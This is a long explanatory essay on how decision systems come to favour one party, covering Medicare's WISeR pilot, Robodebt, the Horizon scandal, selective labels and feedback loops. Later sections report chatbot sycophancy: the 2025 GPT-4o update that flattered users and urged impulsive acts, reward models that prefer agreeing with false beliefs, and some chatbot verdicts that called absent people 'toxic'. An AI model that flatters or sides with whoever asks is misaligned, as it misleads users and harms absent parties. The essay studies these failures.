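Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors directly and has rarely required prior authorisation (approval before treatment). On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators.

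In each state, one company handles the reviews, and CMS encourages it to use AI. A doctor can treat the patient without first requesting a review, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. Either way, the company arbitrates between Medicare on one side and the patient and doctor on the other.

Medicare's usual regional contractors also review some claims, and CMS pays them for what the reviews cost. WISeR vendors instead get a share of the spending they avert, a difference that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes in GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). The formula appears in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). For each denial that qualifies,

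payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The benchmark is the average amount Medicare recently paid in that state for a visit that included the service, excluding the patient's share. The discount is the proportion of such claims that the usual contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. It is meant to keep the vendor from profiting from savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier reflects the vendor's scores for accuracy, speed and similar measures.

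The vendor earns nothing for an approval. With a discount of 3 per cent and full marks for quality, it earns $485 for denying a treatment with a benchmark of $2,000 and $4,850 for denying an implant with a benchmark of $20,000.

CMS pays the vendor for a denial only if the denial stands. It does not pay if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and the vendor then approves it, or if the doctor bills for the treatment anyway and wins an appeal. If the vendor denies the same request several times within 120 days, CMS pays only once.

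### What a wrongful denial earns

Suppose doctors or patients contest 10 per cent of wrongful denials and win 80 per cent of those cases. Then 8 per cent of wrongful denials are reversed, and the vendor keeps 92 per cent of the payment on average. In the $2,000 example, the vendor earns about $446 from a wrongful denial.

The threshold formula assumed that the reviewer loses something from a wrongful denial. If we count only the payment, *D* is now negative because the vendor gains from the error. A vendor that cared only about the payment would deny every request, including those it was certain were valid. Any restraint must come from other losses the vendor would suffer or from professional conscience.

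Appeal rates differ widely between types of insurance. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, patients and doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of prior-authorisation denials in 2023, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of the appealed denials, according to the health policy organisation KFF. With these rates in place of the illustrative ones, the vendor would keep about 90 per cent. In the Affordable Care Act insurance marketplaces, insurers denied 19 per cent of in-network claims in 2024, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*. Customers there have typically appealed fewer than 1 per cent of denials, so a reviewer would keep more than 99 per cent.

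But these rates cover all denials, and the calculation needs the rate for wrongful ones. People with good cases are presumably more likely to appeal. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported that, in a sample of Medicare Advantage denials from 2019, 13 per cent of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. The 2023 figures imply that insurers reversed about 9.6 per cent of all denials. If 13 per cent of denials were also wrongful in 2023, and every reversal corrected one of them, appeals corrected about three quarters of the wrongful denials, and the reviewer would keep only a quarter of the money. The assumption about reversals is extreme, because many appeals succeed on new documents and do not show that the first decision was wrong. The share the reviewer keeps is probably between a quarter and nine tenths.

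WISeR could fall outside that range. A doctor cannot formally appeal against a refused authorisation. She must first treat the patient, submit a claim that Medicare will deny, and appeal against that denial. Most doctors may be unwilling to implant a costly device on those terms, and if the patient never has the procedure, there is no claim to appeal. Resubmitting a request is much easier, so most corrections will probably happen at that stage.

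### How far the safeguards offset the incentive

CMS argues that the design discourages improper denials, and its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the main protections: a licensed clinician must confirm every denial, doctors can resubmit requests as often as they like and ask to speak to a clinician, the vendor pays for all these reviews, CMS audits decisions, and the vendor loses its payment when a denial is overturned.

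Losing the payment is a weak deterrent on its own. A vendor that wrongly denies a claim and loses the appeal earns nothing, just as if it had approved the claim. Its only additional loss is the cost of the extra work.

That cost can matter if enough doctors resubmit. In the $2,000 example, suppose a clinician's review costs the vendor $50 and each contested denial costs it another $150. If doctors contest a share *q* of wrongful denials and win 80 per cent of the time, the vendor's expected gain from a wrongful denial is

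485 − 50 − *q*(0.8 × 485 + 150) = 435 − 538*q* dollars.

The gain disappears only when doctors contest about 81 per cent of wrongful denials. For a $20,000 implant that share is higher, because the payment rises with the price of the treatment while the cost of reviewing a file may not.

Figures from Texas suggest that second looks are common. Cohere Health, the vendor there, approves about 62 per cent of requests on first submission and 84 per cent after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that did not pass at first. If some of those approvals came before Cohere issued any denial, they resulted from the clinician safeguard and are weak evidence of how often doctors contest a refusal.

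The protection against repeated payments has a gap, because the guide counts a request as new if it arrives more than 120 days after the first decision. If a patient is refused in January and tries again in June, the June request could therefore lead to a second payment. Even if the vendor approves it, the January payment is not cancelled.

Audits could do more, because they can catch errors that nobody contests, but the penalty has to be large. If CMS audited one wrongful denial in twenty, it could cancel a 92 per cent gain only by fining the vendor more than 18 times the payment for each error it found. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for the pilot's records, found that the quality multiplier reduces payments by only 5 to 10 per cent for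 low scores.

A vendor paid $485 per denial would earn $3.88 million from 8,000 rightful denials. If it added 2,000 wrongful denials and 92 per cent of them stood, it would have 9,840 payable denials and earn about $4.3 million, even after a 10 per cent cut for poor quality. Any vendor that can increase its payable denials by more than about 11 per cent earns more despite the cut.

But CMS has stronger powers. It can withhold all payments or remove a vendor from the pilot, which a vendor with years of business at stake has good reason to fear. It also told vendors to start exempting reliable doctors, those who submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and have at least 90 per cent approved. A vendor can't earn anything from an exempt doctor's requests. It could keep such a doctor in the system by denying slightly more than a tenth of her requests, but it would then have to pay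 to review the rest.

The safeguards therefore reduce the incentive but may not remove it. Their strength depends mostly on how often doctors resubmit and how readily CMS uses its most severe penalties. The effectiveness of requiring a clinician depends on how carefully each one reads the file, and these clinicians work for the vendor.

### What the first year shows

According to EFF, two vendors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health, which covers Washington State, denied more requests than it approved. By comparison, Medicare Advantage insurers approve more than nine requests in ten. But they review a much wider range of treatments, while CMS picked the WISeR services because it suspected overuse. The guide also allows vendors to deny requests that contain technical errors or lack documents, and doctors were still learning the rules. A denial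 over paperwork differs from a decision that a patient doesn't need treatment, though it can still earn a payment if the doctor gives up.

The payment formula does not determine how vendors behave. All six are paid under it, yet Cohere reports approving most requests. Innovaccer, the Ohio vendor, told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve everything automatically until it was. It gave up payments by doing so. The states differ in their doctors and their mix of services, so these contrasts can't isolate the effect of pay, but they are evidence that not every vendor denies as much as it can.

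Between January and March 2026, CMS wrote to four of the vendors about their performance, according to letters that EFF obtained and Hanson describes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old, although it was supposed to decide within three days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. Innovaccer's portal was still not working after an extended deadline, and CMS threatened to withhold the company's pay. In its letter to Virtix, CMS complained that some decision letters had parts missing or no text at all, and it doubted, given the company's pattern of denials, that Virtix was keeping to the pilot's rules.

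Only the Virtix letter concerns which way decisions went. The payment formula does not explain the delays, because a vendor earns nothing until it issues a denial. Genzeon accepted full responsibility for its backlog, and Zyter blamed a compressed timetable and technical faults that it said had not affected clinical review. Delays still hurt patients, and Hanson cites a survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval.

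In a May 2026 legal decision, GAO concluded that the notice launching WISeR was a rule, which CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO also found, Hanson reports, that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the vendors. That finding matters for any audit because it identifies who decides, but GAO did not examine whether the vendors decide fairly.

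### Why fewer procedures do not prove a lean

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of the pilot's effects in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. They used a national database of health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country from two years before the launch to six months after it. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that steroid injections for back pain fell by 15 per cent relative to other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20 per cent. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, which suggests that prior authorisation caused the drop.

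*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reproduces raw figures showing that injections fell by 7 per cent in the pilot states and rose by 14 per cent elsewhere. Growth in the other states accounts for two thirds of that gap. The estimate therefore relies on the assumption that injections would have grown similarly in the pilot states without the programme, though the stable figures for the omitted services make this more plausible.

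The study gives good evidence that WISeR reduced treatment, but it can't show whether vendors favour Medicare. Suppose doctors in one state gave 1,000 injections a month before the pilot, 300 of which did not meet Medicare's criteria. A fair reviewer might stop 150 of those 300, while one who favours Medicare might stop only 50 of them, along with 100 injections that did meet the criteria. Either reviewer would cut the total by 15 per cent. Neprash likewise says the key unanswered question is whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

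Some of the missing procedures may not involve a denial. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection. In February his clinic told him he now needed approval, so he had to return about a month later. When the clinic asked him to come a third time to fill in a form, he stayed at home. Other patients may have postponed treatment. The drop in injections shrank from about 21 per cent in the first quarter to 9 per cent in the second, which is consistent with doctors and vendors learning the new approval process. However, the drop in other services shrank only from 21 to 18 per cent.

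The level of treatment before the pilot was not neutral either. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each procedure, so the doctor who recommends an injection often earns money from it. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (AcademyHealth and Yaver, 2026), which harshly criticises WISeR, acknowledges that this can encourage unnecessary treatment. If it has, a fair reviewer would reduce the number of procedures, and it would be suspicious if the number did not fall.

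CMS bases its defence on this argument. Its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) cites an estimate that a quarter of US health spending is wasteful. It also cites CMS's earlier experience with prior authorisation. Medicare spent $51 million on a group of outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, in the second half of 2019, and $35 million in the same months of 2023, when prior authorisation was in place. An evaluation of a similar scheme for routine ambulance trips found no harm to the quality of care or access to it.

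These precedents support prior authorisation better than they support WISeR's way of paying for it. In the earlier schemes, Medicare's usual contractors reviewed the requests and did not earn a share of what they refused. Reviewers following the same process could make different decisions if they were paid differently.

Independent clinicians could determine whether the vendors' threshold for denial is too low by checking random samples of both denials and approvals against the coverage criteria. It would be too low if the vendors refused many valid requests and granted few invalid ones. CMS's audits could supply this evidence if they sample approvals as well as denials.

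WISeR was still running in early December 2026. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have cut off the pilot's funding, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The temporary law that now funds the government expires on 11 December, so opponents may try again in the next spending bill.

### Robodebt

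A reviewer can also favour one side by changing who has to prove what. WISeR does this mildly. If a doctor who skipped prior authorisation does not send medical records within 45 days of the vendor's request, Medicare denies the claim, even if the patient needed the treatment. CMS says it already required the same documents, so the pilot mainly changes how often somebody asks for them. Australia's Robodebt scheme went much further, raising debts against people when evidence was missing.

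From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used automated data-matching to look for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only annual earnings. The software divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

The arithmetic can fail for people with uneven earnings. In a simplified example, a benefit pays $550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman works for 13 fortnights at $1,600 each and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights of the year and correctly receives $550 in each of them. Her annual income is $20,800, which averages $800 a fortnight. At that income, she would be entitled to only 550 − 0.5 × (800 − 100) = $200 a fortnight. The software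 therefore calculates an overpayment of $350 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, a total debt of $4,550, although she owes nothing.

This error favoured the government when people had worked for only part of the year, because averaging assigned some of their wages to periods when they had earned nothing. The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Officials had previously checked with employers when the records disagreed. Under Robodebt, the government asked recipients to explain the difference, sometimes years later. If they did not reply or no longer had their payslips, the government could treat the average as their actual income and demand repayment.

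Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals rejected debts calculated this way, but the tribunal did not usually publish its first-level decisions, and the government did not appeal them to a level where a public ruling could have stopped the practice. Galanter had described repeat players using the same tactic. In November 2019, after Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, the government conceded that averaging did not provide a lawful basis for it. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of that.

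The rule that produced this bias was simple enough that an auditor could find the fault by testing one invented case, such as that of the woman above. Most recipients saw only their own demand and couldn't compare it with anyone else's.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In Britain the law helped to move the burden of proof. In 1999 the Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon. Sub-postmasters, who run local branches as independent businesses, had to use it and make good any shortfall it showed. Between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 of them in cases that relied on Horizon data. In 2019 the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon had created false shortfalls. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in 2024.

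Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, the body that reviews English law, considered this requirement unnecessary and hard to satisfy, and Parliament repealed it on the Commission's advice. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not.

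The presumption saves time with machines nobody doubts, such as a clock or an ordinary till. It worked badly for sub-postmasters because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults. Defendants needed evidence to challenge the system, but often could not get it without first persuading a court that there was something to find.

A system can also be reliable overall while the shortfalls it reports are weak evidence of theft. Suppose that, in one year, software faults create false shortfalls in 20 of 10,000 branches, and dishonest staff cause real shortfalls in another 20. The software is free of such faults in 99.8 per cent of branches, but only half of the reported shortfalls come from theft. A court judging a branch with a shortfall has to decide which group the branch belongs to. If the court presumes that the software works, it treats all 40 shortfalls as theft.

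In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. The presumption was still law when the consultation closed that April. Reform is difficult partly because a strict rule would force prosecutors to prove that every breathalyser and phone record is reliable, while a loose one would leave defendants dependent on records their accusers control.

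## How a system learns to lean from past decisions and one-sided feedback

People chose the pay formula in WISeR and the averaging rule in Robodebt, but training can also make a system favour one side without anyone choosing that. The system may copy earlier decisions that already favoured one side, never get feedback on one kind of mistake, or get most of its corrections from one party.

### Copying past rulings

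In the 1970s Dr Franglen, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a program to choose which applicants to interview. He studied how the selection panel graded applicants and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90 to 95 per cent with the panel's. By 1982 it was doing all the initial selection. In 1986 two senior lecturers reported it to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of discrimination. The program had marked down women and applicants whose surname or birthplace suggested non-European origin. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview for that reason. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, stressed that the program added no new bias and was "merely reflecting that already in the system".

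That bias was demographic, but a program fitted to the decisions of arbiters who favoured insurers would favour insurers in the same way. Such programs are usually tested by how often they match past decisions, which rewards them for copying the bias. The leaning arbiter described earlier decided 1,000 disputes and gave party A 200 wins that its opponents deserved. If those were the closest cases, because the arbiter required slightly less proof from A, a model that learned the lower standard would match all 1,000 decisions, while a perfectly fair model would match 800. A developer who chose the model with more matches would choose the one that favours A, and more decisions by the same arbiter would not help.

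Models can pick up the habits of individual judges. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) used 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists factors for the judge to consider but doesn't rank them. Zambrano trained some models on a single judge's rulings each and compared them with a general model trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings by many judges. The best single-judge model scored 92.85 per cent on F1, a measure of accuracy that penalises both false alarms and missed cases, against 82.63 per cent for the general model. Part of that gap may exist because the best of many models was compared with just one, and because a judge who nearly always gives the same answer is easy to predict. But the single-judge models did poorly on other judges' cases, which suggests that they had learned personal habits. Because the law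 allows so much discretion, those habits are not necessarily a lean towards one side.

In US asylum cases, an applicant faces the government, so a judge's habits can favour one side. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) found that two extraneous factors, the political climate and the individual judge, had a predominant influence on decisions. Removing the judges' names from the training data would not remove the judges' influence on the outcomes.

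The description of the facts can also favour one side. Researchers rarely have access to the parties' filings, so they usually train models on the facts stated in the judgment, which the judge wrote after reaching a decision. In criminal cases, according to *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), these accounts often assume guilt, and models trained on them learn the prosecution's perspective.

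Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how much models that predict legal judgments rely on wording that gives away the result. They picked out 200 suspect three-word phrases, such as "claimant failed to", from 33,158 UK employment tribunal claims. A model that saw only those phrases scored 56 out of 100 on F1. The full model scored 62, and employment law specialists who read the same summaries scored about 51. Outscoring the specialists was therefore weak evidence that the models had legal skill.

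When the researchers removed the phrases and retrained the model, it still scored 61.6, and they concluded that old judgments remain usable after careful cleaning. That may be too optimistic, because other giveaways may have survived. The researchers used a language model to find the phrases, and a law professor who checked a sample of 30 agreed with its classification only 53 per cent of the time. Even without giveaways, a model still learns what tribunals decide, including any lean they have. The same risk applies to the awards used to train the AI Arbitrator.

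### Mistakes that never reach the data

A developer can try to avoid this problem by training on what happened after a decision, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. But the decision often determines whether anyone can observe the outcome. In the standard example, from Lakkaraju and colleagues' *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), a court learns whether a defendant will fail to return for trial only if the judge grants bail.

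Let *Y* be the outcome, *X* the facts on file, and *D* = 1 a decision to release. The judge needs to know *P*(*Y* | *X*), the chance that a defendant with those facts will abscond. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the records provide only *P*(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance among defendants whom a judge chose to release. The two differ if judges noticed something that isn't on file, such as a supportive family in the courtroom. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then yield only a range of answers, unless the analyst adds assumptions that the data can't confirm.

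Computer scientists have studied a simpler version, the "apple tasting" problem, since 1992. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) takes up this problem, in which a packer learns to recognise rotten apples by sight but can check an apple's quality only by tasting it. A claims reviewer is in a similar position if the insurer investigates the claims it has paid but not the ones it refused, because the reviewer's feedback then covers wrongful approvals but not wrongful denials.

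Suppose an insurer covers 100 new treatments, and 10 per cent of the claims for each are invalid. Its software pays and investigates the first ten claims for each treatment, then refuses further claims for any treatment where more than a quarter of the paid claims were invalid. By chance, about seven of the treatments will have three or more invalid claims among the first ten. The software will pay no more claims for these, so it will never collect the evidence that would correct its estimate. If a treatment has unusually few invalid claims among the first ten, the software keeps paying, and its estimate soon approaches the true rate. The uncorrected errors therefore accumulate against patients.

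*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) analyses why systems that always act on their current best guess do badly under these conditions, which also arise in lending and fraud detection. If instead nobody investigates paid claims and many patients appeal, the software will learn only about wrongful denials and drift towards patients.

Differences between reviewers can recover some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that if an insurer assigns claims to several reviewers, a claim that one would refuse may go to another who approves it. This doesn't help with claims that every reviewer refuses. For those, the 2018 work on expert consistency proposes treating the experts' shared judgment as the truth. That seems sensible if the experts are skilled and have no stake in the decision. But if they all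 refuse a valid type of claim because they share a lean, the method will teach the system that those refusals were correct.

### Systems that decide where to look

A small difference can grow if a system's past findings determine where it looks next. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved this for a simple model of software that directs police patrols. Each day one officer visits neighbourhood A or B, with a probability proportional to the crimes already on record there. Any crime the officer finds goes on record. If *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the recorded crimes, and λ<sub>A</sub> and λ<sub>B</sub> are the chances of finding a crime on a visit, the next recorded crime comes from A with probability

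*n*<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>A</sub> / (*n*<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>λ<sub>B</sub>).

The more crime the software has on record for an area, the more likely it is to send an officer there, and those visits create new records. If the crime rate is 10 per cent in area A and 11 per cent in area B, the officer eventually goes only to B. If the rates are equal, the split of visits between the two areas settles at a random level that depends on the starting records, and the software never learns that the rates are equal.

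The researchers also simulated patrols in two districts of Oakland, California. Matching patrols to crime rates would have sent 57 per cent of officers to the district with more crime, but their model sent every officer there. Adding crimes reported by residents to the data reduced the error but did not remove it. An insurer that chose which clinics to audit by counting past findings would create the same loop, and could end up auditing only one clinic even if its rate of faulty claims was barely higher than the others'.

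A British government system had a loop of this kind in its design. The Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green, amber or red, and officials had to justify approving a red one to a senior colleague. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), a nationality associated with many "adverse events", which included refused visa applications, could be put on a list that guaranteed a red rating. A red rating made refusal more likely, and each refusal helped keep the nationality on the list.

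About 99.5 per cent of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59 per cent of red ones. That gap alone proves little, because a tool that correctly identified weak applications would also produce one. The Home Office denied that the tool was discriminatory and withdrew it in August 2020, before a court could examine it. The department never revealed how the tool weighed its inputs, so outsiders cannot tell how many refusals the loop caused.

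### A simple model of one-sided appeals

Appeals can expose hidden mistakes because the loser has a reason to report them, but they work less well if one party appeals much more often than the other. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers.

An arbiter decides disputes between A and B and shifts slightly towards whoever wins an appeal. A appeals 40 per cent of the errors against it and B appeals 5 per cent. Appeals succeed equally often for both, and nobody appeals a correct decision. Let *E*<sub>A</sub> and *E*<sub>B</sub> be the numbers of errors against each party. The arbiter stops moving when the pushes from the two sides balance:

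0.40 × *E*<sub>A</sub> = 0.05 × *E*<sub>B</sub>, so *E*<sub>B</sub> = 8 × *E*<sub>A</sub>.

B therefore suffers eight times as many errors as A. The success rate cancels out, so better appeal judges would not change this ratio if they were equally good for both sides.

Suppose that the arbiter starts with 60 errors against each party per 1,000 disputes, that 80 per cent of appeals succeed, and that each time the arbiter halves its errors against A, it doubles its errors against B.

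| Errors against A | Errors against B | All errors | Appeals A wins | Appeals B wins | All reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 120 | 19.2 | 2.4 | 21.6 |
| 40 | 90 | 130 | 12.8 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| 30 | 120 | 150 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 14.4 |
| 21 | 170 | 191 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 13.6 |

Reversals fall by more than a third while errors rise by 59 per cent. The arbiter is replacing errors that A would have appealed with errors that B will probably accept. In the last row the two parties win the same number of appeals, which an overseer could easily mistake for balance. Under these assumptions, the last row also has the fewest reversals the arbiter can achieve, so a manager who adjusted the system to minimise reversals would produce the same lean without any automatic learning.

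The lean is larger if B also presents its appeals badly. If A won 80 per cent of its appeals and B only 40 per cent, B would suffer 16 times as many errors. The lean is smaller if the arbiter also learns from something other than appeals. No one seems to have published a measurement of this loop in a working arbiter, although appeal rates are low in the American insurance schemes described earlier.

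### Training on users' approval

The evidence from deployed systems is better for language models that learn from their users' ratings. When someone asks a chatbot who is right in a quarrel with a landlord, only that person can rate the answer, because the landlord never sees it. This corresponds to an appeal rate of zero for the landlord in the appeals model, so only other parts of the training can limit the lean.

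On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. Engineers had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed the model's memory and the freshness of its data. In its early assessment, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it believed these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users and please them) in check.

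OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required before launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive. The episode is strong evidence that a sycophantic system can reach the public, but weaker evidence about the exact cause, because OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

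Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mechanism. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's preferences between answers to train a reward model, which then scores the language model's answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Let *p* be the proportion of a model's original answers that agree with a user's false belief, *m*<sub>1</sub> the average weight that training gives to agreeing answers, and *m*<sub>0</sub> the average weight it gives to correcting ones. Then training changes the proportion that agree by

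*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>) / (*pm*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *p*)*m*<sub>0</sub>).

Agreement therefore increases whenever *m*<sub>1</sub> is larger than *m*<sub>0</sub>, and the increase is larger when the model was unsure. If *m*<sub>1</sub> is 1.5 and *m*<sub>0</sub> is 1, a model that agreed half the time will agree 60 per cent of the time, while one that agreed 2 per cent of the time will rise only to about 3 per cent. This is a problem for arbiters because the disputes that reach them are often close.

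The researchers then tested several public reward models on factual questions with a user's mistaken belief added. For each question, they compared 64 answers that agreed with the user with 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers used the scores to choose among a model's answers, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts. The resulting bias favours whoever is asking, so the same model can support opposite sides of a dispute.

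*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites ELEPHANT, a 2025 test in which 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48 per cent of cases.

People also seem to like one-sided verdicts. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of the conversations they flagged, Claude called people who weren't there "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average. This is a correlation, and it covers only users who chose to give a rating. Still, training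 a system to maximise such ratings could lead it to produce more of these verdicts.

Approval can still be useful as one signal among several. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give an answer a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with users' actual reactions. The paper still recommends combining the model with separate checks on factual accuracy and safety, because on its own it mainly rewards a positive tone.

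### Random review of decisions nobody appealed

The most direct remedy is to pick decisions at random, whether or not anyone appealed, and have someone decide them again. Once the appeals model settles, a random sample of 500 decisions would contain about 85 errors against B and 11 against A, while successful appeals from 1,000 decisions would reveal about seven of each. Reviewing the sample at $50 a file would cost $25,000. The method needs good reviewers and a sample that includes decisions for both sides.

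The US Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, shows how this can go wrong. From 1984 it reviewed random samples of its judges' decisions, but only those that granted benefits. GAO's *Social Security* reports that reviewers examined 6,000 of these decisions in the 1985 fiscal year and sent 91 per cent on for payment, after a delay for the claimants. The agency didn't evaluate the results or use them to advise its judges. Federal courts upheld only 12 of the 136 agency reversals that claimants challenged. Claimants presumably took their strongest cases to court, but this is still a poor record if the reviews are to serve as a source of correct answers.

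A later programme, begun in 1998, also sampled only favourable decisions. It aimed to identify incorrect awards, according to the agency's inspector general (SSA OIG). A system trained on the findings of either programme would have learned only about errors that cost the government money. The agency re-established quality review in 2010, according to its manual on *Quality Assurance Reviews*, and by 2011 it was sampling both favourable and unfavourable decisions that had not been appealed.

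A file cannot show whether a rejected borrower would have repaid, so the system must occasionally approve a case it would normally refuse. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a 2015 talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat recommends adding some randomness to live decisions for this purpose, which means letting some fraudulent payments through. An insurer could likewise afford to pay a few doubtful claims, but a court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random.

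### Weighting the feedback

An easier remedy is to give more weight to feedback from the party that rarely provides it. In the appeals model, each of A's successful appeals would count 1/0.40 = 2.5 times and each of B's 1/0.05 = 20 times. The pushes then balance when the two parties suffer equal numbers of errors. Ensign and colleagues applied the same principle to simulated patrols by discarding more of the records from the neighbourhood that police visited more often, and the allocation of patrols moved closer to matching the true crime rates. They only filtered the data going into the software, so the method would also work on a system whose inner workings are secret.

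The weights have to be right, though. If B really appeals only 2.5 per cent of the errors against it, a weight of 20 leaves it with twice as many errors against it as A. Finding the true rate requires a random review to estimate how many errors went unappealed. Large weights also magnify the effect of chance. With 60 errors against each side, an estimate based on B's appeals would typically be off by about 34, compared with about 9 for A's. No weight can help a party that never appeals. The method also assumes that the errors a party appeals resemble the ones it doesn't, which is doubtful if people appeal mainly when large sums are at stake.

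### Assessors who do not know the parties

Developers can also ask people with no connection to either party to label the training cases without seeing the parties' names. Shapira and colleagues suspect that some sycophancy arises because the person who writes a question also rates the answers, and prefers answers that repeat their own mistakes. They conjecture that independent raters would reduce it, but haven't tested this. Independent raters might still reward an answer for being supportive, or share the user's misconception.

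Hiding identities takes work, because names and other clues can appear anywhere in a file. Lumb and Vail (2000), in *Difficulties with anonymous shortlisting of medical school applications*, studied whether it was feasible for applications to Leeds medical school. Removing too much can also discard proper evidence, which sometimes includes a party's past conduct. Anonymity also can't hide the parties' roles. An assessor who reads a disputed medical claim without any names still knows which side is the patient and which is the insurer.

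## Built-in leanings of language models used as judges

Careful labelling of past cases does not remove every leaning, because a system built on a general-purpose language model inherits that model's habits. Researchers study these habits in model judges, which are language models that decide disputes or choose between competing submissions. Most of the evidence comes from models that read two answers to a question and pick the better one, usually so that a developer can compare chatbots. This task is simpler than arbitration. The same habits could affect disputes over money, but the percentages may be different.

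### How a model judge gives its verdict

The operator writes a prompt that sets out the model's role, the material and the format of the reply. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave each model a question and two answers labelled A and B, and asked for its reasoning and a verdict of A, B or tie in a fixed format. A program then extracts the verdict and ignores the reasoning. Other model judges give each answer a score, and the program picks the answer with the higher score.

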